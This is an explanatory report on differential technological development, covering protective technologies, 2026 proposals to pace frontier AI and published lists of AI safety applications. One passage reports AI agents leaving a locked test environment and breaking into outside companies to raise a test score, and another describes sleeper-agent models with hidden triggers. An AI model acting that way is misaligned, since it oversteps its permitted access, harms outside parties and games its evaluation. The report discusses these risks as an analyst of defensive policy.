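The usual examples of speeding up a technology are the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo programme, which landed people on the Moon. Sandberg estimates that each brought its goal forward by at least a decade. But he considers them bad models because both grew out of national security races and used a noticeable fraction of a superpower's budget. Few protective technologies will have such a race or budget behind them. The Manhattan Project is also an awkward precedent for DTD because it accelerated one of the most dangerous technologies in history.

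Solar power is a more useful precedent. The original motive may have been concern that fossil fuels would run out, with pollution and climate change becoming strong motives later. Early research was costly and the electricity could not compete on price, but governments and companies persisted. The price of solar modules has fallen by about 20% each time the total number ever shipped has doubled, a pattern called Swanson's law. After n doublings,

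price = starting price × 0.8^n

so five doublings leave 0.8^5, or about 33%, of the original price. Ten doublings leave about 11%.

Five doublings also multiply total shipments by 32, and each doubling takes as many modules as the industry has shipped until then. Early doublings are therefore cheap. A government that buys panels when hardly anyone else wants them can lower the price substantially with a modest order, while the same order thirty years later would make almost no difference. Cheaper modules then attract more buyers, who pay for the later doublings. If total shipments double every two years, the price falls by about 11% a year.

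The curve does not show how much of the fall in solar prices came from deliberate support. Part of the link between sales and price comes from low prices increasing sales, and Sandberg's list of causes includes spillovers from similar products, which might have helped solar even without that support. Theodore Wright described the same pattern for aircraft production in 1936, and similar curves hold for other low-carbon energy.

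Mass-produced protective technologies, such as air filters or diagnostic tests, could plausibly follow a curve like this. There is less reason to expect it for something people invent only once, such as a vaccine against a particular virus. Research in a new area, by contrast, often brings large gains at first and smaller gains later, so a little money may achieve a lot in a neglected field. Sandberg adds that research is most likely to solve a social problem when it improves a standard technical core that already exists. If the problem requires entirely new tools, they may come too late or not at all.

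### Post-quantum encryption

Sandberg sees a clear case of DTD in the effort to replace today's encryption before quantum computers can break it. The case is unusually favourable because engineers know the danger and can work on the replacement without a quantum computer. But their deadline is earlier than it looks, because an attacker can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once a quantum computer is available. If a message must stay secret for ten years, its sender needs quantum-safe encryption ten years before that computer exists.

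An early start also gives experts time to find mistakes in the protection. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for quantum-safe digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. It had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The model worked with one researcher for 60 hours, and this cost about $100,000.

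Cryptographers measure a key's strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles the work of an attack. If a scheme should take 2^128 steps to break, halving its strength from 128 bits to 64 leaves 2^64 steps, about 18 billion billion times fewer. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to the website PostQuantum.com. It didn't have to be replaced anywhere because nobody had deployed it.

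Anthropic's unreleased models later found a weakness in the mathematics behind schemes that had already become standards. Many quantum-safe schemes use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, and rely on certain problems about those grids being hard to solve. The current US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA use "structured" lattices, which have an extra algebraic pattern that makes them more efficient, but the new attack exploits that pattern.

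CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, reports that the attack needs a large quantum computer. Against the present standards, it also needs vastly more computation than the best known attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. Its importance is "asymptotic", meaning that it concerns larger and larger keys. If engineers scaled up the standards in a certain way, the standards' security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than experts had believed. The group thinks it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack in the near future. Whether these will make it practical is unknown.

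CIRG still recommends continuing the transition, because a quantum computer could break the old encryption with far fewer resources than the new attack requires. It also recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations and designing systems so that engineers can replace a broken scheme quickly. This advice is sensible for protective technologies in general, because a protection that everyone adopts can fail everywhere at once, and having it in time helps little if nobody can repair it.

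AI helped both attackers and defenders here, since the same set of results strengthened the theoretical case for unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but may offer fewer avenues for attack. Encryption also shows that a property that makes a technology hard to ban can help a protective technology spread. Officials in the 1990s could not keep encryption code from crossing borders, and the same portability now makes replacement encryption easier to distribute, though organisations still have to install it.

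### The unilateralist's curse

The number of people who can act independently affects bans and protective projects in opposite ways. A ban suffers from the unilateralist's curse, because a single actor's mistake can undo it. With 20 independent actors, each 5% likely to make that mistake, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

For a 95% chance that nobody acts, each actor's chance of error would have to be about 0.26% (roughly one in 390), which is lower than most committees achieve.

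The same calculation works in favour of protective projects, which need only one willing funder. If each of 20 funders has only a 5% chance of recognising a good proposal, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them pays for it. Sandberg therefore sees value in having many evaluators who think differently.

This advantage depends on one funder being enough. If the project needs at least two of the 20, the chance falls to 26%, and an effort on the scale of Apollo may have only one possible sponsor. A protective technology may also need many people to adopt it. One laboratory can develop a vaccine alone, but it can't end an epidemic unless many people accept the vaccine. The freedom to proceed without agreement also lets funders support a harmful technology that they mistakenly think is protective.

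### The case for speed, and the case against relying on it

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, prefers accelerating beneficial AI applications to slowing risky ones. Its *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) gives two reasons, that acceleration is more cooperative and that it is easier.

Many people are earnestly trying to develop powerful technologies, and delay often harms them and others, so anyone who tries to slow them down becomes to some extent their adversary. Beneficial applications can attract a larger coalition because nearly everyone can support them, even people with different priorities. Sandberg similarly expects new funding to excite researchers and threats to existing funding to meet resistance. He also warns that DTD will meet opposition wherever people see the situation as zero-sum. Substitute technologies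 are especially likely to face this opposition because they take customers from existing producers, as margarine did from the dairy industry, which resisted it.

The argument that speeding up protective technologies is easier than slowing dangerous ones rests on the unilateralist's curse and on competition. If one investor or developer drops an innovation after being discouraged, another may pursue it for the same reward. Someone who wants to build a protective tool can start without a consensus, though some of the gain may be lost if the market would have supplied a similar tool anyway. The argument is strong against trying to slow an industry one company at a time, but weaker against a law that binds every company. Forethought thinks slowing risky AI developments should be part of the portfolio, but considers it less promising and less neglected than speeding up protective ones.

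In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They expect attack to be much easier than defense for some technologies, such as biological weapons, and they expect advanced AI to eventually reach many actors, including terrorists, if regulation is light. Nuclear deterrence works by threatening retaliation, which would do little to deter a suicide terrorist. Defenders would therefore have to block each kind of attack, and quickly enough to keep up with new weapons.

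A small calculation shows why Barnett and Scher consider this such a strong requirement. If there were five independent kinds of catastrophic attack and a 90% chance of an adequate defence against each, the chance of being protected against all five would be 0.9^5, or 59%. That would leave a 41% chance that at least one kind of attack had no adequate defence. Each defence still removes some risk, but promising defences are not a reason to give up on delay.

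Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development on demand. They hope it would lead to an internationally coordinated "Halt", which might last decades. They admit a Halt would be difficult to implement and would delay AI's benefits.

Such a ban would have one large advantage under Sandberg's conditions. Training the most capable models takes many thousands of advanced chips, which are expensive and hard to hide, and ASML's position lets governments intervene in the supply. Most of the other conditions are unfavourable. The incentives to build AI are enormous, and several companies and at least two rival states would have to comply. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that the hardware needs could change.

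### Attempts to slow AI in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They wrote that companies might soon automate AI research and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for a slowdown now. Like Barnett and Scher's Off Switch, these tools would give governments an option for later.

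The signatories wanted governments involved because every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the players would be better off if they all held back, but each does better by going ahead whatever the others do. The unilateralist's curse comes from mistakes, which better information can correct, whereas a company in a prisoner's dilemma may fully understand the danger and still go ahead.

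A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had left a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later applied the reasoning behind DTD to his company's own product, suggesting that AI development be paced so that society would have "enough time" to "harden around some of these new capability levels".

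In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up. On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined five principles for legislation. The table combines that essay with details from *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) and *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

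| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does voluntarily |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | Companies assess a frontier model whenever its training or internal use begins, and disclose serious incidents | Publishes risk reports |
| Testing and auditing | Government or licensed outsiders test models and can block both training and release | Agreed in October to outside assessment by the nonprofit METR |
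| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders work inside companies with access like that of employees | Has begun working with such evaluators |
| Speed limit | A much more capable model waits perhaps 60 to 90 days before it helps improve later models | Waits 14 days |
| Pacing the frontier | Companies may not pass capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security | Has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models |

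The speed limit targets "recursive self-improvement", in which AI models help build better models, which then help build still better ones. During Anthropic's 14-day period, researchers may not use the new model to make future models more capable, but they can use it for safety and security work. The rule therefore delays the danger while speeding up protection. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 others. It has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems, many with the help of its models.

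A 14-day wait delays progress by less than 14 days, because people and older models continue the research. If the new model would make research k times as fast as its predecessor does, a wait of w days costs

delay = w × (1 − 1/k)

A 14-day wait delays development by a little over two days if k = 1.2, seven days if k = 2, and nearly thirteen if k = 10. The Straits Times reports METR's finding that AI help of all kinds makes Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, so k is probably well below 2 at present. The rule would therefore have little effect now. It would have more effect as self-improvement gets stronger, which is when Amodei most wants a limit, but even then a 14-day wait would be a weak limit.

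The mathematician Olle Häggström makes this complaint more forcefully in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He assumes that six more generations of models would take AI beyond anyone's control and that all progress stops during each wait. Six waits of 14 days would then postpone the catastrophe by 84 days, while the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for the law would postpone it by about 12 to 18 months. The longer delay would be useful only if people developed adequate safeguards in the meantime.

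Other critics think the plan goes too far. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to their own advantage. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

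Sandberg's history gives some reason to take Sacks's suspicion seriously, since established industries have often asked for restrictions in the name of the public interest that also hurt their rivals. Amodei's case differs from the dairy industry's because the restrictions would apply to Anthropic's own product, and the proposed law would cover only companies at or near the frontier. Most of the small models that Sacks mentions would presumably be exempt, but a start-up trying to reach the frontier would have to comply, and the fixed costs could be a real barrier. Exempting small models is also risky, because people can download some of them and remove most of their safeguards.

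Other companies have said they support limits. On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, under which companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. But by December 2, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen reported a voluntary accord but no new laws or real enforcement.

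Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. In the November essay, he argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that AI has great benefits and can be built safely. Häggström wants companies to stop even if their competitors do not, because someone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so.

The delay one company can cause by stopping depends on its lead over the others. A dangerous capability arrives when the fastest remaining developer reaches it, and Amodei says the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. If the others carried on, a company that stopped would probably delay the capability by a few months at most. Häggström's side of the debate calls its position "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". A longer delay would depend on raising awareness, with the company's decision persuading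 governments or competitors to stop as well.

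## The protective technologies and AI applications that the lists name

Advocates of DTD also have to decide which protective technologies they want to arrive first, and they have published lists of candidates since 2002. The early lists are mainly medicines, physical defences and very broad ideas such as superintelligence. The later ones are mostly AI applications, such as using AI to find weaknesses in software. None of the lists is formally ranked.

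### Defences against engineered diseases and nanorobots

Bostrom briefly named protective technologies in the ethics and policy recommendations at the end of his 2002 paper. For biotechnology, he wanted more research into vaccines, antibacterial and antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics. Sensors and diagnostics show where a disease has spread, protective gear keeps people from catching it, and drugs treat those who do.

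Bostrom had a reason not to rely on vaccines alone. Australian researchers trying to design a contraceptive virus to control mice had recently made, by accident, a mousepox virus with 100% mortality. It killed half of the mice that had been vaccinated. A good mask would presumably work as well against an altered virus as against an ordinary one, because it doesn't depend on the immune system.

Bostrom hoped for a "global nanotech immune system" against destructive nanorobots, which would have to find and disable hostile replicators wherever they appeared. He also described how engineers could prevent accidents by avoiding self-replication, keeping the machines in sealed environments, making them depend on a chemical that doesn't exist in the wild, or designing them so that almost any mutation stops them working. Like other safety technologies, these precautions depend on the user's cooperation.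 Bostrom worried more about malice than accidents, so the immune system mattered more.

He thought a few technologies were especially worth promoting because they could reduce many risks at once. One was superintelligence, which he wrote could advise people on policy and would greatly speed up nanotechnology, shortening the time between the first dangerous replicators and adequate defences. In the earlier illustration of a ten-year gap with a hazard of 2% a year, research that went ten times as fast would shorten the gap to one year and cut the chance of catastrophe from 18.1% to 2%.

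That calculation assumes that superintelligence doesn't help attackers. Nielsen objects that if it helps offence more than defence, it makes the situation worse. Even equal help could cancel the benefit. If superintelligence shortened the gap to a tenth but also made the yearly hazard ten times as high, the chance of catastrophe would be 18.1% again.

Bostrom's other broad risk reducers were intelligence augmentation (ways of making people smarter), information technology and surveillance. He expected these technologies to improve individual and collective thinking and to make necessary regulations easier to enforce. Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default, and notes that many people see it as a tool of tyranny.

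Bostrom ranked the dangers but not the protective technologies. He put the dangers in rough order of how likely each was to cause sudden human extinction, with deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second, and badly programmed superintelligence and engineered pathogens a little lower. He offered this order only as a basis for discussion. Elsewhere in the paper he recommended fairly cheap measures against particular risks, including surveys of near-Earth asteroids, stockpiles of antidotes, better disease monitoring and quarantine rehearsals.

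### Tools for deliberation and oversight

The AI Objectives Institute drew heavily on the 2022 preprint by Sandbrink and his co-authors when it planned its research. The internet security pioneer Peter Eckersley founded the institute, a non-profit laboratory that applies existing AI models to social problems rather than trying to build more capable ones. The institute described its plans partly to attract collaborators and criticism.

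The institute sorts its work into three categories. The first is "paradigms" for safe and governable AI, which include technical insights and principles for deploying AI systems. The second is support for civilisational resilience, meaning tools that help people notice threats, defend themselves and make informed decisions. Some of these tools identify machine-generated content, and others help people work out what they want. The third is "prefiguration", which means experimenting now with ways society could use much more powerful AI later.

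The Open Agency Architecture belongs to the first category. It is a design for institutions that want to use highly capable AI. An institution would divide a problem among components, each an AI system or a person with a limited, verified role, instead of giving the whole problem to one large model. People would oversee the points where the components connect.

Suppose a health ministry wanted to distribute a scarce vaccine this way. One system could forecast demand and another could propose deliveries, but an official would have to approve the plan before a third system placed any orders. A bad forecast might still mislead the official, but the forecasting system couldn't order anything by itself. The institute planned a prototype to show that a modular design can match or outperform single large models in limited learning environments.

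Another of its projects, Talk to the City, helps large groups deliberate. People answer a questionnaire in their own words. The software groups similar viewpoints and creates a chat interface for each group, using a large language model, the kind of AI behind ordinary chatbots. A policymaker can question the groups almost as if each had sent a delegate to a citizens' assembly. The institute suggested uses ranging from union decisions to finding out what people in refugee camps need.

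The follow-up questions are the weak point, because the answers come from the model and not from any refugee. For example, a camp manager might ask the group that wants cleaner water whether it would accept a later opening date for the school in exchange. The institute acknowledges that current language models are too unreliable for some purposes, and it wanted to start with small experiments.

It doesn't rank its projects or consider them a conclusive list of the best ideas. It did plan a paper that might help to set priorities. The paper would treat AI development as a repeated game. In each round, civilisation chooses which capabilities to use, and each choice increases or reduces its autonomy in later rounds. People's justified confidence that AI systems usually tell the truth would be worth protecting in such a game, because people who can't tell true information from false will probably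 choose worse in every later round.

### Two lists from 2024

In January 2024, Nielsen made seven suggestions for practical DTD in notes he wrote mainly for himself. He called them "higgledy-piggledy" and incomplete, and didn't rank them. He admitted that the most serious omission was conventional safety engineering.

Only three of Nielsen's suggestions are technologies. Self-sustaining space colonies would put some people out of reach of some destructive technologies on Earth. Nielsen concedes that only the very largest organisations could build one, but he thinks people with much less money could contribute in underfunded niches. Some people hope brain-computer interfaces will put humans on a more equal footing with future AI, but these devices might also let companies or governments influence what people think. Nielsen expects early choices about ownership, security and central control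 to make a large difference. The third technology is "ASI-for-DTD", artificial superintelligence that a company would develop and use to work on protective technologies.

The other four suggestions are institutions and methods. Nielsen would like a venture capital fund for protective technologies, perhaps funded by taxes on harmful activities. He also suggests AI Safety Watch, a blog that would analyse AI safety incidents and eventually build a database of them. A third idea is to change science so that researchers start new fields more often, since people who study catastrophic risks have struggled to establish theirs. The last is better ways to provide public goods, which benefit people whether or not they pay.

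One such mechanism is the dominant assurance contract. Suppose a flood barrier costs €10,000 and is worth €150 to each of 100 households. An organiser asks every household to sign a contract and pay €100, on condition that all the others do too. If anyone refuses, the organiser cancels the project, returns the money and gives each household that signed an extra €5. A household that signs gains €50 if all the others sign and €5 if they don't. A household that refuses gains nothing, so signing is the better choice whatever the others do.

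In this simple version, one stubborn household can stop the barrier from being built. The scheme also works only if the organiser knows roughly how much the barrier is worth to people. That would be much harder to find out for protection against a global catastrophe. Nielsen doesn't propose an AI application for this purpose, though later authors suggest AI for related problems of cooperation.

Sandberg published a more conventional list of technologies later that year. His chapter draws on the same research as *Risk-sensitive innovation*, whose intended users include research funders, regulators and companies. His examples include quantum-safe encryption, but most of them concern biology.

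He starts with gain-of-function research, in which scientists give pathogens new and dangerous properties to study them. He suggests universal vaccines against the whole class of pathogens under study, and built-in weak points that would make an escaped pathogen less dangerous.

Another entry is better screening of DNA orders. Many laboratories order DNA online, and a malicious customer could use the same services to obtain parts of a pathogen. A supplier can check orders against a list of known dangerous sequences, but that won't catch harmful sequences that aren't on it. Sandberg therefore wants researchers to develop screening that does more than check a blacklist. He adds that benchtop machines, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, will also need new safeguards.

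Sandberg also includes several ways to contain genetically modified organisms. In "xenobiology", scientists give an organism a different genetic code, so that its genes are useless to ordinary organisms and can't spread to them. He warns against letting such organisms gain an advantage over natural ones. Safe Genes, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, has worked on ways to control, inhibit and reverse gene editing, and to clean up after a release. Sandberg's remaining biological entries are better detection and handling of biohazards, and faster development and distribution of vaccines. He points out that these would be worth having anyway.

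Sandberg's main entry for AI is alignment, which means designing systems that are motivated to behave safely, or that at least don't pursue goals harmful to people. He considers this more promising than confinement, because a self-driving car can't be kept away from people the way a factory robot can. Alignment makes AI safer but isn't an application of AI. Sandberg also reports the argument that safe superintelligence could protect people against nearly every other global risk, though he calls the argument widely debated and thinks there may be risks that even superintelligence can't handle. He doesn't rank his entries.

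### AI for forecasting, negotiation and safety research

Every entry on Forethought's March 2025 list is a use of AI. The list, in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025), has nine applications in three groups: epistemic, coordination-enabling and risk-targeted. The paper is written for people who already work on reducing existential risk.

The epistemic applications would help people foresee problems and decide what to do. AI forecasting tools would estimate how likely future events are, especially new technologies and their strategic consequences. People would need a way to check the tools' track records. Of the events that a tool gives a 70% chance, about 70% should happen. Two governments that trusted the same tool might find it easier to agree on how close a dangerous technology is. For "collective epistemics", AI systems would check facts or evaluate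 how truthful other AI systems are, so that people know which sources to trust.

The third epistemic application is AI for philosophy, which would help people reflect on moral questions or try to answer them directly. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt hope it would prevent subtle but catastrophic moral errors, including errors by superintelligent AI with poor philosophical foundations. Such a tool seems much harder to test than a forecasting tool, because a moral argument can't be checked against what happens by a certain date.

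The coordination-enabling applications are meant for cases where people fail to reach an agreement that would benefit them all. Automated negotiation tools could explore more options than human negotiators have time for, and they could handle private information without passing it on. Suppose a seller would accept €80 and a buyer would pay €100, but both bluff until the deal collapses. If they gave their real limits to a confidential system, it could propose €90. Each would still have some reason to misstate their limit, so confidentiality alone doesn't guarantee a deal. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt hope these tools will help AI companies and countries find alternatives to racing one another.

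Automated treaty verification would help parties that want an agreement but don't trust each other to keep it. A state may refuse to admit foreign inspectors because they could steal military secrets. An AI inspector could examine everything and report only whether the state had broken the treaty. Both sides would have to trust the inspector's software and hardware, which may be as difficult as trusting each other. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt add that sufficiently robust AI systems could enforce parts of a treaty.

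The last application in this group is structured transparency, which means revealing certain facts while keeping everything else private. AI could monitor whether anyone is building an extremely destructive weapon, or show AI developers how people use their models, without exposing everyone's private affairs. It has the same purpose as the surveillance on Bostrom's list but is meant to intrude less on people's privacy.

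Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that coordination tools could also do harm. A small group might use them to take and keep power. Tools that make commitments binding could help someone extort others with credible threats, or could let humanity lock in permanent choices before it is wise enough to make them.

The risk-targeted applications deal with specific dangers. The first is automating AI safety research, including theoretical alignment, mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and AI control (preventing harm even from a model with bad goals). If AI takes over this research early enough, relative to AI capabilities research, safety techniques might keep up with more complex systems.

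AI tools for information security would make it harder to steal powerful models and harder for a rogue model to copy itself to computers outside the developer's control. If fewer groups had such models, governments and companies might also find it easier to agree to slow down.

The ninth application is AI-enabled monitoring for pandemic pathogens. One form would screen DNA orders, as in Sandberg's proposal, and the other would look for signs that a dangerous virus is spreading, early enough to contain it. Early detection matters a great deal because outbreaks can grow exponentially. If cases double every three days, a system that detects an outbreak nine days earlier finds it at one eighth of the size, because cases double three times in nine days.

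Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt mention several smaller ideas as well, which would become practical once AI makes intellectual work cheap:

- A contact-tracing app could give each person individual advice about exposure to a disease.
- A strategy database could work out what each new piece of information implies for everything else in it.
- A negotiation tool could examine what many different coalitions would think of a proposed agreement.
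- AI developers could assess how each possible change to a model would affect its alignment before making the change.

They also say that using AI to improve crop yields might indirectly reduce existential risk slightly, if food shortages make war more likely. But they guess that the highest-priority applications will fall into their three groups, because people have to identify a problem, coordinate on a strategy and then carry it out. They don't rank the groups or the entries, and they say in a footnote that the grouping is not definitive.

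Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think that perhaps around 30% of people in the existential-risk field should already be making these AI applications a focus, and that more than half could reasonably work on related projects once the applications become very important. These figures are judgements with no calculation behind them. They argue that the area is underexplored for its importance, and that directing AI systems' work well is valuable because those systems will do a growing share of important work. They also think many people can contribute in parallel, whereas people who work on policy tend to compete for influence over a few important decisions.

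### Projects for the US government

*The Launch Sequence* (2025) is a collection of essays from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, in which outside experts propose sixteen AI projects, seven of them concerning security. The institute published fifteen of the proposals in August 2025 and one in September. In the foreword, *Preparing for Launch*, it argues that the US government should influence the order in which AI capabilities arrive, and it invites people to build the projects.

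| Security project | What it would do | Danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics | Produce the data that AI needs to detect new outbreaks reliably | Epidemics |
| Operation Patchlight | Use advanced AI to give defenders an advantage over hackers | Cyberattacks |
| The Great Refactor | Automatically harden important open-source software | Attacks that exploit memory errors |
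| A Sprint Toward Security Level 5 | Protect American AI against the most capable states | Theft or sabotage by foreign states |
| Preventing AI Sleeper Agents | Test American models in an effort led by the Department of Defense | Hidden harmful behaviour in AI models |
| The Infinity Project | Use AI and mathematics to prove and improve results in science and security | Undetected errors |
| Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification | Build privacy-preserving checks into AI hardware | Misuse of AI and lack of trust |

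Metagenomics means sequencing all the genetic material in a sample, such as a city's wastewater. An ordinary test finds only the pathogen it was designed to detect, while metagenomics can also find one that nobody has seen before. But a sample contains genetic material from a huge number of harmless organisms, so an AI system needs plenty of data on what is normal before it can reliably detect something new. The project therefore mainly involves collecting data.

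The Great Refactor deals with a common software flaw. Some programming languages let a program read or write memory that does not belong to it, and attackers can use such errors to steal data or take over a computer. Rewriting the program in a safer language can remove many of these errors, but this is slow by hand and there is a vast amount of old code. AI could do much of the rewriting. The institute expects slow government procurement to delay the use of the improved code in critical infrastructure and wants officials to start on that problem early.

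A "sleeper agent" is an AI model that behaves normally until a trigger appears, such as a certain phrase or date, and then does something harmful. Ordinary tests will probably miss it because the testers don't know the trigger. The institute proposes that "red" teams attack models while "blue" teams defend them, which would give the defenders practice against opponents trying to fool them.

The institute also mentions pandemic defences that aren't among the sixteen projects. It supports far-UVC light, which can kill airborne germs, and vaccine platforms that scientists can quickly adapt to a new disease. It thinks these may come into use too slowly to stop the worst pandemics, so it also wants DNA suppliers to screen orders and check who their customers are. If early versions of an AI model turned out to have dangerous biological abilities, the government could use the time before wider release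 to stock up on protective equipment and monitor wastewater.

The other nine projects are for science. Two would change how the government pays for research, one by funding large AI-driven laboratories and the other by giving block grants to laboratories that generate real-world data. Another two would release more data for training AI, one from many kinds of institutions and one from the US Food and Drug Administration's records of failed biotechnology products. The rest are an official programme of AI benchmarks, automated replication of scientific studies, robotic laboratories for new materials, a database of peptides (short chains of amino acids) for finding antibiotics, and a map of the connections in a mammal's brain. The institute hopes the map will help researchers make AI more robust and solve problems in neuroscience.

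Most of these science projects would not qualify as protective technologies in the narrow sense that Sandbrink and his co-authors use. The institute includes them deliberately, arguing that the original conception of DTD considers the risks of new technologies but not their benefits. To illustrate what people lose through slow progress, it cites an estimate by the grantmaker Jacob Trefethen that a set of achievable medical technologies, including better vaccines against malaria and tuberculosis, would save about 3.6 million lives a year.

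This criticism fits the 2022 definition better than Bostrom's, which was broad enough to include a malaria vaccine.

The Institute for Progress presents the sixteen projects without ranking them. It has also invited proposals of 200 to 400 words for a further edition, which will add projects to help institutions adapt to advanced AI.

### Near-term tools for better decisions

Forethought returned to the subject in February 2026 with a series on what AI could soon do for human reasoning. In *Design sketches for a more sensible world*, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2026) group the tools into five clusters: collective epistemics, personal decision support, strategic awareness, coordination and assurance. The paper is for both developers who might build the tools and readers who have trouble imagining them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call the clusters loose and think the most useful tools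 may be quite different from the sketches.

Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026), a companion article on strategic awareness, describes three tools in more detail. One, "ambient superforecasting", would let people ask a question about the future as easily as they search the web and get an estimate as good as a superforecaster's. Another, "scenario planning on tap", would let them read a plausible account of what might happen if they took a certain action, and then examine the reasoning behind it. These two would complement each other, because a vivid story can seem much more likely than it is, and a forecast could correct that impression.

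The five clusters in the 2026 series contain tools meant to help people deal with whatever problems arise. Unlike Forethought's earlier list, the series has no cluster specific to one danger, such as pandemics or the theft of AI models.

### Which applications recur

The table includes only AI applications, so it leaves out Bostrom's medicines, for example, and most of Sandberg's biology.

| List | AI applications named | Danger addressed |
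| --- | --- | --- |
| Bostrom, 2002 | Superintelligence for policy advice and faster development of defences | Destructive nanorobots and many other risks |
| AI Objectives Institute, after the 2022 preprint | Open Agency Architecture, Talk to the City, tools that identify machine-generated content, tools that help people clarify their aims | AI that people can't govern, poor collective decisions |
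| Nielsen, January 2024 | Superintelligence for developing protective technologies | Catastrophic technological risks in general |
| Sandberg, 2024 | Safe superintelligence, as an argument he reports | Nearly all other global risks |
| Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, March 2025 | Forecasting, collective epistemics, philosophy | Unforeseen problems, misplaced trust, moral errors |
| | Negotiation, treaty verification and enforcement, structured transparency | Races, broken agreements, secret weapons |
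| | AI safety research, information security, pathogen monitoring | Loss of control over AI, theft of models, pandemics |
| Institute for Progress, 2025 | Pathogen detection, software repair and hardening, mathematical proof, scientific research | Epidemics, cyberattacks, slow scientific progress |
| Forethought, February 2026 | Forecasting, scenario planning, and tools for collective epistemics, personal decisions, coordination and assurance | Avoidable mistakes during the transition to advanced AI |

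Superintelligence appears on three lists. The most common narrower applications are tools for judging information and tools for helping groups cooperate, which are on the AI Objectives Institute list and both Forethought lists. The 2025 lists from Forethought and the Institute for Progress both include pathogen monitoring and better information security. They also include ways to verify how people use AI without invading their privacy, though the Institute for Progress would do this with hardware.

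This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the authors influenced one another. Only the two Forethought lists have an entry for forecasting tools, and Cotton-Barratt worked on both. The AI Objectives Institute started from the 2022 preprint, and the Institute for Progress acknowledges DTD as an influence. The agreement on pathogen detection is somewhat stronger evidence. Bostrom and Sandberg had already wanted better detection, without mentioning AI, and the Institute for Progress included it on a list with quite different aims from Forethought's.

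Several applications appear on only one list: AI for philosophy and the automated enforcement of treaties on Forethought's 2025 list, the Open Agency Architecture on the AI Objectives Institute's, and the automated replication of scientific studies on the Institute for Progress's. Only Forethought's 2025 list has a separate entry for automated AI safety research, although the AI Objectives Institute has the general goal of applying AI to alignment problems.

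## How to judge whether a technology belongs on a list

A funder choosing between the entries on these lists has to judge whether a technology would reduce risk on balance, and whether extra money or work would make it arrive earlier. These two questions match the conditions that Sandbrink and colleagues set for DTD. AI applications raise a further problem, which Forethought discusses in its appendices. Work on a protective application might also speed up AI in general, leaving less time to prepare for it.

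### Technologies that people classify in opposite ways

A preference for defensive technologies is useful only if people can tell which ones are defensive. Nielsen doubts that they always can, and gives five examples. When he discusses cases like these, people often tell him the answer is obvious, but they disagree about what it is.

A second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that would survive an attack and could hit back, is hard to classify as offensive or defensive. It looks offensive because it can devastate another country, but its purpose is to deter anyone from attacking first. Nielsen thinks whether it counts as defensive may depend on details such as the owner's military doctrine and how easily the owner could use the same weapons to start a war.

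A missile shield looks defensive but may not be. Ronald Reagan proposed the "Star Wars" programme to protect the United States from long-range missiles. Many analysts objected that a country behind a shield has less reason to fear retaliation, so it is more likely to strike first. Knowing this, the Soviet Union might have acted rashly.

Suppose a missile shield would cut the yearly chance of nuclear war by 30% if its supporters are right, and raise it by 50% if its critics are. The shield would reduce risk on balance only if the supporters had more than a 62.5% chance of being right (since 0.625 × 30 = 0.375 × 50), but nobody has a good way to measure any of these numbers.

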